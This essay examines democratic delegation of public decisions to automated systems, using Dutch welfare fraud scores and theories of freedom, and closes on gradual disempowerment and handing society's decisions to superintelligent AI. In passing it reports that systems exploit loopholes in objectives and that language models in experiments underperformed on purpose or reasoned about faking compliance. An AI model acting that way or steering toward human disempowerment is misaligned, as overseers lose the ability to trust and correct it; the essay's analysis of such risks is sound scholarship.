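# Delegating power to machines in democracies, and why uncontrolled delegation is seen as a threat to freedom

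## What it means to delegate power to a machine

Governments have used computers to help make decisions about individuals since the 1960s. Software now assesses income tax, issues speeding fines and selects benefit claimants for investigation, and AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) can take actions as well as give advice. A common worry is that a democracy gives up part of its freedom when it hands decisions to automated systems (software that makes or largely determines them) without keeping the means to limit the systems, inspect them, contest their results and switch them off.

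Concern about uncontrolled delegation involves two claims that need different evidence. The descriptive claim is that democratic societies see such delegation as a threat to freedom, which polls, statutes and court rulings can help to test. The normative claim is that they are right to see it that way. No poll can settle this, since a public can fear something harmless or feel comfortable with something that is eroding its freedom. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, includes the delegation of key decisions to AI under the heading of lost human agency. That is some evidence of what specialists worry about, but weak evidence of what electorates think and no evidence that the worry is sound. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues for the normative claim on the grounds that AI gives algorithms, and the companies that develop them, power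 over individuals and communities, whether or not anyone uses that power to interfere with them.

### Delegation between people

To delegate is to give another person, body or system the power to decide or act on one's behalf. The giver is the principal, the receiver is the delegate, and the terms of the delegation are the mandate. The principal always keeps some authority, so giving a house away outright is not delegation. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, defines delegated agency as the transfer of a "bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act", while the principal retains the authority that the mandate records.

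Representative democracy is a chain of such mandates. Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003) compared all 17 parliamentary democracies of Western Europe from 1945 onwards and divided the chain into four stages: voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to its own members, and ministers to civil servants. Each delegate answers to the principal before it, so in theory even a clerk is indirectly accountable to voters. In *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, Strøm (2000) used agency theory, the study of what happens when one party acts for another, to examine where the chain fails. Parliamentary systems turn out to be fairly good at avoiding unsuitable delegates but less reliable at restraining delegates once they are in post. An automated system in a ministry adds one more link to the end of the chain, and the same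 weakness probably carries over. An agency can test a program before buying it more easily than it can monitor what the program does six years later.

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that a legislature may not transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else. The legislature holds that power only because the people, who decided who would make the laws and in what form, granted it the power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". On this view, citizens who agreed to obey an assembly they chose have not agreed to obey rules made by whomever the assembly chooses.

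Locke does leave the people themselves free to appoint a different lawmaker, which might let them give a machine the job by referendum, but he limits the power they could give it. He argues in the same chapter that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and that nobody has absolute, arbitrary power even over his own life, so no vote can confer such power on a ruler. Whoever governs must govern by standing, published laws. The principle that nobody can transfer more power than he has also appears in current engineering. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* requires that each delegate in a chain receive only authority that its principal holds.

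Locke's ban covers making laws, not applying them, which somebody has always had to do. Modern parliaments also let ministries and agencies write detailed rules, within limits that constitutions and courts set. So a computer that calculates a pension does not violate Locke's ban. The ban becomes relevant when a system or its builders decide what the law means.

### Handing over a task and handing over power

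Much of what people call delegation to AI is only handing over a task. A traveller who tells an AI agent to book a flight bears the cost if it books the wrong one. Even here, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. When a public body delegates a decision, though, it also has to consider the person the decision is about.

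A city benefits office for people on low incomes might have too few investigators to check every claim, so it uses a program to score each claimant's risk of fraud, and staff investigate the people with high scores. The office is the principal and the program is its delegate. The claimants are neither, but those under investigation must produce their bank statements.

Standard theories of delegation focus on whether the delegate serves the principal faithfully. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on handing human decisions to machines, Braun (2019) places the delegate's intent to represent the principal's interests at the core of the problem. This focus is too narrow for the benefits office, because the score could serve the office perfectly and still wrong the claimant. As a voter, the claimant is at the start of the democratic chain of delegation, but several steps removed from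 the office, and a single vote gives little influence over how a single case is decided.

From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model (one that derives its rules from past data) to flag suspected cheats among its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that analysed the system, counted 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective assessments.

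### Degrees of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment at a distance. A recent scale, from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sorts agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or mere observer. The user in the benefits office is the caseworker, however, and a scale built around the caseworker has no place for the claimant. For public decisions about other people, these five degrees are more useful:

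1. The system executes a fixed rule. It multiplies the number of children by the legal rate and pays out the sum.
2. The system recommends. It produces a fraud score, and a caseworker decides whether to investigate.
3. The system decides subject to human review. It suspends a payment, and an official checks the suspension and can lift it.
4. The system decides alone. The suspension stands without any official having looked at it.
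5. The system chooses the goals or the rules. Told to reduce losses, it settles what counts as suspicious and what should happen to the people it suspects.

A more capable system does not have to be further down this list. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same point about organisations, and predicts that most real uses of AI agents will stay within the lowest three of its five permission levels.

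In practice, one degree of delegation can gradually become another. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the automation of the Dutch student-grants office. By the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for every grant, but their work had shrunk to pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. The system had gone from recommending decisions to making them, but the law formally confirmed this only in 1986, with an act that laid down the assessment process in detail.

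Turning fixed rules into code also delegates more power than it seems to. Statutes contain vague terms, and whoever codes a statute has to define them. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion in these agencies had moved from the officials who met applicants to system designers who never met them. The designers of the student-grants system coded the provisions on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Locke's objection partly applies here, since the designers' reading worked much like law for the students it affected, though no legislature had written it.

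A learned fraud score is an even odder case. It counts as a recommendation on the list above, but no official specified how much language skills or neighbourhood should count towards suspicion. The system learned those weights from training data, so it also does a little of the rule-making that belongs to the last degree.

Officials' decisions were not always fair before computers took them over. Dutch officials once gave women smaller grants because they assumed women could sew their own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Software put an end to such arbitrary decisions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) rightly argues that judging delegation means asking what it is better or worse than, and for whom.

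### Five conditions of control

Whether a principal is still in control is a separate question from how much power they have delegated. A working test, drawn from law and political theory, has five conditions. Someone entitled to give the power must have authorised it. The power must have limits. The people it affects and the people responsible for it must be able to see how it is used. The people it affects must be able to challenge it. The principal must be able to take it back. Delegation that fails any of these conditions is uncontrolled, though control is a matter of degree because a condition can be partly met. The conditions could be divided differently, and their exact number matters little.

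Human delegates fail these conditions too. Machines make them harder to meet, for reasons that differ from one condition to the next.

Power can move into software without authorisation when no one decides that it should. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, describe a small group of developers at the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines. They work in a separate building and regularly propose modest improvements for management to consider. The developers have no formal power to decide, but in practice they steer much of the software. Ministers and senior managers formally hold the same authority as before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, recommends examining what a system can actually cause as well as what it has permission to do.

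Officials stay within their limits partly because they fear losing a promotion or a job if they overstep, and Braun notes that traditional accounts of delegation rely on incentives to keep delegates in line. A program has no career to protect, so its limits hold only where somebody has built them into procedures and code. These limits are hard to write well. Tomašev and colleagues describe systems that score highly by exploiting loopholes in their objective while defeating its purpose. They write that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite experiments in which language models underperformed on purpose or reasoned about faking their compliance. Mistakes can also do more harm when a system makes decisions on a large scale. When Zouridis and colleagues wrote, computers decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million Dutch tax returns received each year, and other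 agencies used the resulting income figures to settle means-tested payments.

Automated decisions were hard to trace even before AI. The Dutch tax and child-benefit systems did little more than arithmetic, yet Zouridis and colleagues found their decision rules "virtually untraceable", because years of additions had tangled them so thoroughly with the surrounding process that even IT experts could not isolate them. A learned model may have no readable rules at all. There is also a reasonable argument against full disclosure. AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* quotes the Dutch ministry behind SyRI, an earlier fraud-detection system, which warned that if it disclosed its risk indicators, lawbreakers would know which data to concentrate on. That seems a fair reason not to publish the exact indicators, but it does not justify withholding them from a court or an auditor, or leaving claimants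 unaware that the system exists.

Speed does the most damage to the right to challenge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that a system permitted to act directly can produce its effects before anyone has had a chance to look. It says a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Without these, human review becomes what *The social consequences of AI delegation* calls rapid endorsement. Sometimes the law also prevents a challenge. Dutch drivers who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing used to have some hope of a lower fine. Bovens and Zouridis report that the automated scheme that began in 1990 ended this, because the law no longer permitted such reductions and the agency had no means of making them.

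*Delegation Rights* (2026), on AI agents that use people's online accounts, includes revocation in its definition of delegation, because delegation without it begins to resemble a transfer. A public body can keep the legal right to take power back but lose the ability, because the supplier holds the model or the staff who knew how to do the work by hand have left. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts the growing role of private contractors in governmental decisions among the trends that make judicial review of AI necessary. In the agencies that Bovens and Zouridis studied, hundreds of case managers had gone. Correcting past decisions can be harder than changing future ones. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues examined, staff could not delete some codes after the agency had retracted the decision behind them, and could only attach a note of the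 error.

### One score, two offices

Suppose two cities use the same software to score claims for fraud, and it is equally accurate in both. In one, the council voted to use it only to choose which claims deserve a closer look. The city publishes a description of the system. Claimants under investigation learn that a score played a part, and a caseworker who has time to read the file can drop the matter. The city can end the contract with a month's notice, and it still has enough investigators to manage without the software.

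In the other city, a manager bought the program out of the IT budget. A second department has started using the scores to decide whom to pursue for debts. Claimants have never heard of the scores, caseworkers review flagged files too quickly to do anything but agree, and the vendor keeps both the model and the data. A claimant would receive the same score in either city, but only the second city has lost control of the delegation, and an audit of the software alone would miss this. Braun's advice applies here, which is to ask when, why and how to delegate a decision, as well as how to make the machine better at it.

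Real offices fall somewhere between the two. Rotterdam suspended its score in 2021, but outside auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Amsterdam tried harder with its own tool, Smart Check. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public Dutch list of automated government systems, names three impact assessments for Smart Check and records that its use ended in September 2023. The city revised the model when tests revealed bias and then tried it on real applications. Some bias remained, including against women, and according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund this led the city to scrap the system. It later released several versions of the algorithm to journalists who had filed a public records request. Amsterdam came much closer to the first office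 than Rotterdam did, but its score was still unfair. Control does not guarantee good decisions, but it allowed the city to find the bias and stop using the tool.

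## The philosophical argument that uncontrolled delegation threatens freedom

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check because the score was biased, and nobody needs a theory of freedom to object to a biased score. The harder case is the badly run city in the comparison above, where a manager bought a fraud score out of the IT budget and told neither the council nor the claimants. Suppose its score is fair as well as accurate, and everyone it sends to an investigator turns out to have cheated. If honest claimants in that city have lost any freedom, they have lost it without a single wrong decision. The argument that they have runs like this:

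1. An automated system that settles what people receive, or how officials treat them, carries power over those people.
2. People are free only to the extent that power over the important parts of their lives is under control.
3. Uncontrolled delegation puts such power partly or wholly out of control.
4. Uncontrolled delegation therefore makes the people subject to it less free, even if the system decides well.

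Premise 3 is close to a definition, because delegation counts as uncontrolled when it fails at least one of the five conditions (authorised, limited, visible, open to challenge, revocable). Premise 1 looks modest, though it needs an account of what power is. Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, whose truth depends on what freedom is.

### Freedom as non-interference

*Digital Domination* starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's definition of negative liberty as being able to "act unobstructed by others". Under this definition, the honest claimants have lost no freedom, because nobody stopped their money or asked for their bank statements. Premise 2 is then false, because power that never obstructs anyone makes nobody less free. If the score were faulty and honest people had their payments suspended, they would be less free because of the suspensions, not because of the lack of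 control.

A defender of non-interference can go a little further by counting the risk of wrongful interference as a loss of liberty too, as Lazar does in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. The claimants could then object that the vendor might alter the model next year without anyone in the office noticing. But the strength of this complaint depends on how likely wrongful interference is, so it is very weak if the vendor is reliable and the manager honest.

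### Freedom as non-domination

Roman writers contrasted the free person with the slave, who depended on a master's will even if a kind master left him alone for years. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, is the best-known defender of this idea of freedom. *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos 2021), a conversation built out of Pettit's books, illustrates it with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald, a banker, has enormous legal power over his wife Nora, but he dotes on her and forbids her almost nothing except macaroons. Pettit argues that Nora is not free at all in her relations with Torvald, because she would have no protection if he turned against her, although by the standard of non-interference she is about as free as a married woman could be in 1879.

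*Digital Domination* quotes Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. The older literature calls such power arbitrary. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) insists that the word means that nobody checks the power and implies nothing about whether its holder uses it badly, so an arbitrary power can still produce impeccable decisions.

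Pettit argues that unchecked power makes someone unfree as a person only when it is power over the basic liberties, meaning the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society. His examples include managing one's own affairs, moving house and gaining access to material resources, so access to a means-tested benefit plausibly counts. He thinks people need enough protection to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. Critics of the republican view object that a large enough gang could overpower anybody, so by its standard nobody is ever free. Pettit can reply that the test does not require invulnerability, and that social norms can provide some of the protection. This leaves it rather vague how much protection is enough, but claimants at the benefits office clearly have too little.

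In the badly run city, the manager could lower the threshold for suspicion at any time, and the vendor could change the model. An honest claimant keeps her money because these people happen to be decent and competent. She has never heard of the score and feels no fear, but for Pettit, their power over her still makes her less free, even if she discovers it only afterwards.

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who rejects Pettit's approach, argues that the wrong is subordination, or being ranked beneath another person. On Pettit's reading of him, subordination can exist only between individual human beings, and they must be aware of the difference in power. On this reading, neither an office nor a score that its targets had never heard of could subordinate anyone. Kolodny allows that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable for other reasons. Pettit's account still fits the benefits office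 better, because on Kolodny's account the city could improve its position by keeping the score secret.

### Freedom as collective self-government

A people can also be free or unfree collectively. If a few individuals set the terms on which everyone lives, and their power does not express the public's will in any sense, the public is not governing itself. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, illustrates this in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) with the smartphone apps that warned people of contact with a COVID-19 case. The apps could work well only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not feed into health authorities' manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that choice, even though the companies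 may have struck the right balance.

So under this conception, as under non-domination, even a benevolent and accurate system is objectionable if the wrong people control it. A claimant can complain of domination because the score is about her, but any resident of the city can complain that the council never voted on it, including residents who will never make a claim.

Self-government and individual protection from domination can also exist separately. A council might vote openly for a secret score with no right of appeal. The voters would then have governed themselves, at least in a thin sense, but the claimants would be at the mercy of the office. Jamie Susskind's book *The Digital Republic* proposes holding algorithms to standards that a community chooses democratically. *Digital Domination* objects that those standards may themselves violate some members' liberty. Conversely, a manager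 who never consulted the council might run a scrupulous appeals process, protecting the claimants fairly well but bypassing the voters. Authorisation mainly serves self-government, while the right to challenge mainly protects individuals from domination. Limits, visibility and revocation serve both purposes to some extent.

### How much power, and whose?

Lazar also supplies the account of power that premise 1 needs. He distinguishes the power to do things, which is roughly ability, from power over someone, which is the ability to shape that person's life and choices. An "automatic authority" is an automated system that people use to exercise power over others by determining much of what those people may know, what they may have and what their options are. Such a system can affect people's interests directly, as when a program allocates housing, or change their options, as when a lender's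 software disables a leased car as soon as a payment is late. Search engines and social media feeds influence beliefs and desires by selecting what billions of people see.

A fraud score mostly affects interests, but it also affects the beliefs of the caseworker, who opens a flagged file half expecting to find fraud.

Lazar measures power by its degree (how substantial and robust its effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one party has power over). In the benefits office, the degree of power is high when the benefit is somebody's only income. Automation can raise it further even if the penalties stay the same, because, as Lazar points out, a likely penalty affects people's decisions more than one that officials impose only occasionally.

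At first, the score determined only who was investigated. Its scope widened when the second department began using the scores for debt collection, and a record of who used them would have shown the change.

Software differs most from the officials it replaces in how much it concentrates power. A harsh caseworker affects a few hundred people. Rotterdam's model covered about 30,000 welfare recipients, and a vendor that sells one model to 20 cities could change how all their claimants are treated with a single update. Lazar's own example is COMPAS, a proprietary American program that predicts reoffending. An individual could once influence bail decisions across several jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of the company that sells COMPAS can now do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another. When power is this concentrated, very small effects can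 also matter. A platform that shifted each voter by a fraction of one per cent could decide an election in an evenly divided electorate.

These measures show how much is at stake when an office loses control of a program. If the program only sorts the office's post, the loss is an annoyance, but if it can stop 30,000 incomes, the office has taken freedom from many people.

Lazar thinks a system can itself hold power. A program that follows rules written in advance is probably just a tool, and the power belongs to whoever put it in place. A system very likely holds power of its own if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. It does not have to be conscious or morally responsible. By that test the fraud score is still a tool, which belongs to the manager on paper but in practice largely to the vendor, which keeps the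 model and the data. An AI agent that handled thousands of cases faster than anyone could follow would be a better candidate for holding power of its own. Lazar regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases already. That seems premature, because their makers can retrain or withdraw them, unless effective control requires controlling each reply.

### Legitimacy and opacity

For Lazar, showing that power serves good ends leaves open how its holders exercise it and whether they are the right people to hold it. The philosopher John Danaher reaches a similar view by considering legitimacy, which gives a public decision its right to bind people. *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system of governance in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them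 and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software places each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Everyone understands the purpose, and the system wastes less, but no worker can find anything without using the computer. Danaher fears that public decision-making could become similarly dependent on computers through a series of systems, each sensible to adopt but more complicated than the last.

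Danaher thinks a tax authority should do more than tell citizens that its algorithm picks out likely evaders. In his view, treating people as moral equals means letting them scrutinise the factors the algorithm uses, if not every detail of it. He sees three obstacles to this: secrecy laws, machine-learning models that even their programmers cannot fully explain, and the habit of adding new algorithms to older ones. Zouridis and colleagues found this last practice in Dutch tax software.

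The argument's weak point is its demand for understanding. Few citizens understand the tax code either, and most do not conclude that taxation is illegitimate. Lazar sets a more achievable standard, that reasonably competent members of the community can establish that those who govern them follow proper procedures and have proper authority. Journalists, auditors and opposition councillors could arguably do most of this checking for everyone else, provided the office gives them enough information.

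Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, raises a more radical doubt. He argues that opacity makes rule illegitimate when it leads rulers to violate their obligations and the public's rights, not in itself, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by those obligations in the same way. That may be a difficulty for anyone imagining a state run by an algorithm alone, but it has little bearing on the benefits office, which still has duties to its claimants whatever software it uses. Some confusion here comes from loose use of the word "legitimacy". *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on it, though this criticism does not apply to Danaher.

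### Technologies that settle who is in charge

Whether a technology leads to this kind of trouble may depend partly on the technology itself. In the essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished two ways technology shapes authority. Some technologies are flexible. A road network, for example, can connect poor districts to jobs or cut them off, depending on how planners lay it out. Other technologies more or less require a particular pattern of authority. Winner's example was atomic energy, which needs a scientific, industrial and military elite to run and guard it.

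A simple fraud score leaves much of the control with the agency using it, so two cities can use the same one very differently. Large learned models may leave agencies with less control. Furendal, in *Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, expects a handful of multinational companies to build most of the AI that public bodies adopt. These companies would build for a world market, while each agency would apply the AI under its own laws and to its own patchy data. An agency that can neither build nor retrain such a model gives up some control when it signs the contract.

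Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had worried much earlier about both the machines and the people who use them. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he discussed a reviewer's idea of a machine for governing. He thought such a machine was unlikely to take control of humanity by itself, and that some group was much more likely to use it to control everyone else. In a 1960 article for *Science*, he also warned about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. He wrote that anyone who starts a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His point was that speed can remove what this account calls revocability, even when the off switch works.

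Recent republican writers have applied non-domination to AI. *Digital Domination* describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements will not spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what an algorithm might do, much as Nora hides her macaroons. The example is a little too minor to support the conclusion, since Pettit sees no need to protect people against trivial penalties. The argument is stronger where people cannot leave, as in welfare or health care.

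In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) focuses on such sectors. She divides the people involved into "shapers", who develop and deploy a system, and the "affected". The shapers dominate for three reasons: they make the decisions, technical opacity leaves gaps in accountability, and wider social structures make it harder for the affected to contest what happens. Making a system explainable solves only part of this problem, since an office could fully explain a claimant's score and still offer her no appeal.

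### A machine has no will

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) raise an objection from within republicanism. Domination, as Pettit defines it, requires an agent who can interfere intentionally and at will, and a program has neither will nor intentions. Replacing an official with a program therefore removes a possible dominator, and people's fates no longer depend on that official's mood or on whether they showed enough deference. In his latest paper, Pettit also requires a dominator to be aware of their power, which if anything strengthens the objection.

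This is right about the program, but there are still people behind it, as Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge. They say a bank's lending algorithm may simply encode the bankers' interests. In their view, automation reduces domination only if the people's representatives, or those to whom they delegate authority, put the system in place, if citizens can contest its decisions, and if it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept. These requirements overlap heavily with the five conditions of control, which is why *Digital Domination* treats their argument as complementary to its own. Sparks and Jayaram defend controlled delegation, and the badly run city fails at least the first two of their requirements.

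It is harder to identify a dominator when a system has no will and nobody effectively controls it. The manager may have retired, the vendor may have gone bankrupt, and the staff may not dare switch the program off because they no longer know how to pay people without it. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke would say that domination does not require a dominator. Sparks and Jayaram discuss her example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. The mugger could overpower men and women alike, but he could expect punishment for attacking a man. Women in that society are dominated because of their lower standing, whether or not a mugger turns up. Claimants whose complaints nobody has to hear would be in a similar position.

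Gädeke's answer stretches the concept of domination a long way. The idea of collective self-government explains the case more simply, because a people whose welfare system keeps running when nobody can change it no longer governs that part of its life, whether or not there is a dominator. John Dewey made this point in 1926 when he wrote that a tool can become a master "not because it has a will but because man has not", in a passage that Lazar uses as an epigraph.

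In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they consider remote from their concerns. The debates about handing society's main decisions to such systems, and about gradual disempowerment (the loss of human influence through many small delegations), concern that possibility.

### Officials are arbitrary too

Replacing software with a caseworker may not protect a claimant from arbitrary treatment, since the caseworker may dislike her accent. Sparks and Jayaram argue that official discretion is itself a form of domination. In their example of the police, a law may allow searches on "reasonable suspicion", but even if citizens had an equal say in passing it, officers still decide whom to stop. Pettit accepts such discretion if people can contest decisions, abuses are punishable, the officials are trustworthy by local standards,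 and the law rests on equal influence and on reasons that all can accept. In his view, an unwelcome decision under these conditions is just "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram doubt that these conditions are enough, and they add that trust in particular is hard to achieve.

They also cite Frank Lovett, another republican, who argues that even self-serving rules are better than none, because once a powerful group publishes its rules, the people under it can plan their lives and do not have to curry favour. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar whose work Danaher discusses, goes further and suggests that members of privileged groups may prefer human discretion because they expect it to be biased towards them. Danaher does not endorse this, since programmers can write old biases into new code, and the evidence from both Dutch cities supports his point.

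All this is a good reason not to idealise officials, but it does not refute premise 2, which applies to anyone with power, human or machine. The advantages that Lovett describes also belong to published rules, and claimants cannot plan around a learned score they have never heard of. Such a score may treat everyone consistently, but then its mistakes are consistent too, and a claimant cannot hope for a different official next time.

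Sparks and Jayaram think people can blame officials in a way that they can't blame software. A judge evaluates the defendant, and the defendant can resent the judge in return, which makes the two slightly more equal. People can criticise a program, but it makes little sense to reproach one. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much democratic community depends on this. It probably depends more on appeals. A claimant whose payment has stopped mainly wants it back, so an official's capacity for shame helps her most when it leads the official to reopen her case.

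### The claim of the better decider

If a system really does decide better than people, perhaps people ought to obey it. The strongest support for this idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, though he was not writing about machines. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate for someone if she will act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by trying to work things out herself. A patient who follows a pharmacist's instructions is a simple case. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies the thesis to AI in government. On the face of it, every improvement in the technology strengthens the case for the machine's authority.

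The thesis supports less than it seems to. *The Service Conception*, an article on Raz's theory, bases the test on the reasons that apply to the person who follows the command. Authority has to serve the people under it. A tax program might pass, since a taxpayer has reason to pay her share and the program is more likely than she is to calculate it correctly. A fraud score might pass for the caseworker, who has to choose which files to open. It doesn't pass for the claimant, because it gives her no guidance and the office uses it to decide what to do to her.

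Raz also excludes matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. For a people, if not for an individual, how forgiving a welfare system should be may be another such matter. A further condition is that people must be able to form reliable beliefs that an authority is legitimate. Placani examines this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* and bases her criticism of Raz on it. A secret score fails the condition, however accurate it is. A model with a published and independently tested track record might satisfy it even if its workings stayed obscure, much as patients trust drugs they could not explain.

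*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democracy's authority legitimate. Danaher draws a parallel with epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, a threat described by the political philosopher David Estlund. If good outcomes confer legitimacy, and some group is better at finding them, that group should apparently rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because political authority must be justifiable to the people under it in terms they can accept. The same objection applies if the expert is a machine. Danaher still gives results some weight, since a respectful procedure that reliably produced terrible decisions would not be legitimate either. Accuracy is a good reason to delegate a decision, but it does not justify giving up the means of checking that the accuracy lasts.

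### Time and consent

Delegation can also make people freer. *Digital Domination* warns about AI but acknowledges that it may give people more free time by taking over menial work, and Lazar notes that people use AI to increase individual freedom. An understaffed tax office can use AI to find evaders it would otherwise miss, and the recovered money pays for services that give other people more options. Caseworkers who no longer have to do calculations have more time to listen to the people they serve.

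These gains are real, but they come from the delegation itself, and the office could have most of them with the controls in place. It would lose some, because appeals take up hours that the software saved, and some cities will save nothing if a person has to read every file. The sensible response is to vary the controls with the decision. Furendal suggests that transparency and accountability may be enough for routine, low-stakes decisions made by fixed rules. Decisions that involve value judgements or serious consequences, he argues, need more public scrutiny and cannot be left entirely to machine learning without a loss of legitimacy. Lazar's measures could help to distinguish the two kinds of decision, and degree would probably matter most.

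Consent is a more complete defence only when people can realistically refuse. A traveller who asks an AI agent to book her flights has agreed to the arrangement and can end it, so no one should call her oppressed. The claimant can also tick a box accepting automated processing, but if the alternative is no income, her doing so shows only that she needs the money. Lazar describes automatic authorities as systems "whose power over us we have automatically accepted", but this kind of acceptance is more like habit than agreement.

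Voters could consent on everyone's behalf by electing a council that buys the software openly. That would satisfy only one of the five conditions, authorisation. Locke denied that a people could give a ruler absolute power even if it wanted to. According to Sparks and Jayaram, Pettit requires that individuals and groups be able to contest public decisions, so that a majority cannot dominate them either.

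*Digital Domination* uses an example from Pettit about consent. An alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks up the drinks cupboard. The friend interferes, but in support of a choice the drinker has made. If the friend then refused ever to return the key, no matter what the drinker later decided, the drinker would have acquired a master by asking for help. The drinker stays free because he can still end the arrangement, so consent is not a substitute for the ability to withdraw it.

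### What argument alone cannot settle

On two of the three conceptions of freedom, then, a system can make people less free without making a mistake. How many people this affects is an empirical question, since the badly run city is hypothetical and may resemble few real benefits offices or most of them. Anyone who defines freedom as non-interference will want to know the rates of error and misuse before worrying. A republican needs to know whether the checks that exist on paper work in practice. Experiments can test, for instance, whether caseworkers who review flagged files ever overrule the score.

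It is also unclear from argument alone whether lost control can be recovered. Rotterdam suspended its model and Amsterdam ended its trial, so recovery is possible in some cases. Only real cases can show whether a city could do the same after depending on one supplier for ten years.

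## The dispute over handing society's decisions to superintelligent AI

Amsterdam could drop its fraud score and go on paying benefits, but a society that relied on AI for most of its economy and government might have no other system to return to. It could reach that point through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small delegations that nobody intends as a surrender, or through a handover, in which people deliberately give society's main decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than they are. By late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing about this in public. Marshall (2026) told *Time* readers in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that the world was approaching a point where machines could take over "key decision-making across global society".

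### Losing control without deciding to

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the best-known argument that people could gradually lose control. AI researchers use "alignment" for how far an AI system does what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions too. They think economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Neglecting people therefore harms the institutions themselves. This need for people may matter more than the votes and strikes, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

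From there the mechanism runs roughly like this:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work that institutions need people for, including the work of deciding.
2. Competition rewards those who replace people. A firm that keeps close human oversight acts more slowly than its rivals and may go under.
3. As institutions need people less, people have less influence over them. A strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' jobs.
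4. Markets and governments already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, possibly to the point where they cannot feed themselves.

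The economy currently depends on people as both workers and consumers. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and labour's share has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and customers have earned the money to pay for it. If AI does the work, wages no longer give people that spending power. They might still live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but lose their say over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy looks rich.

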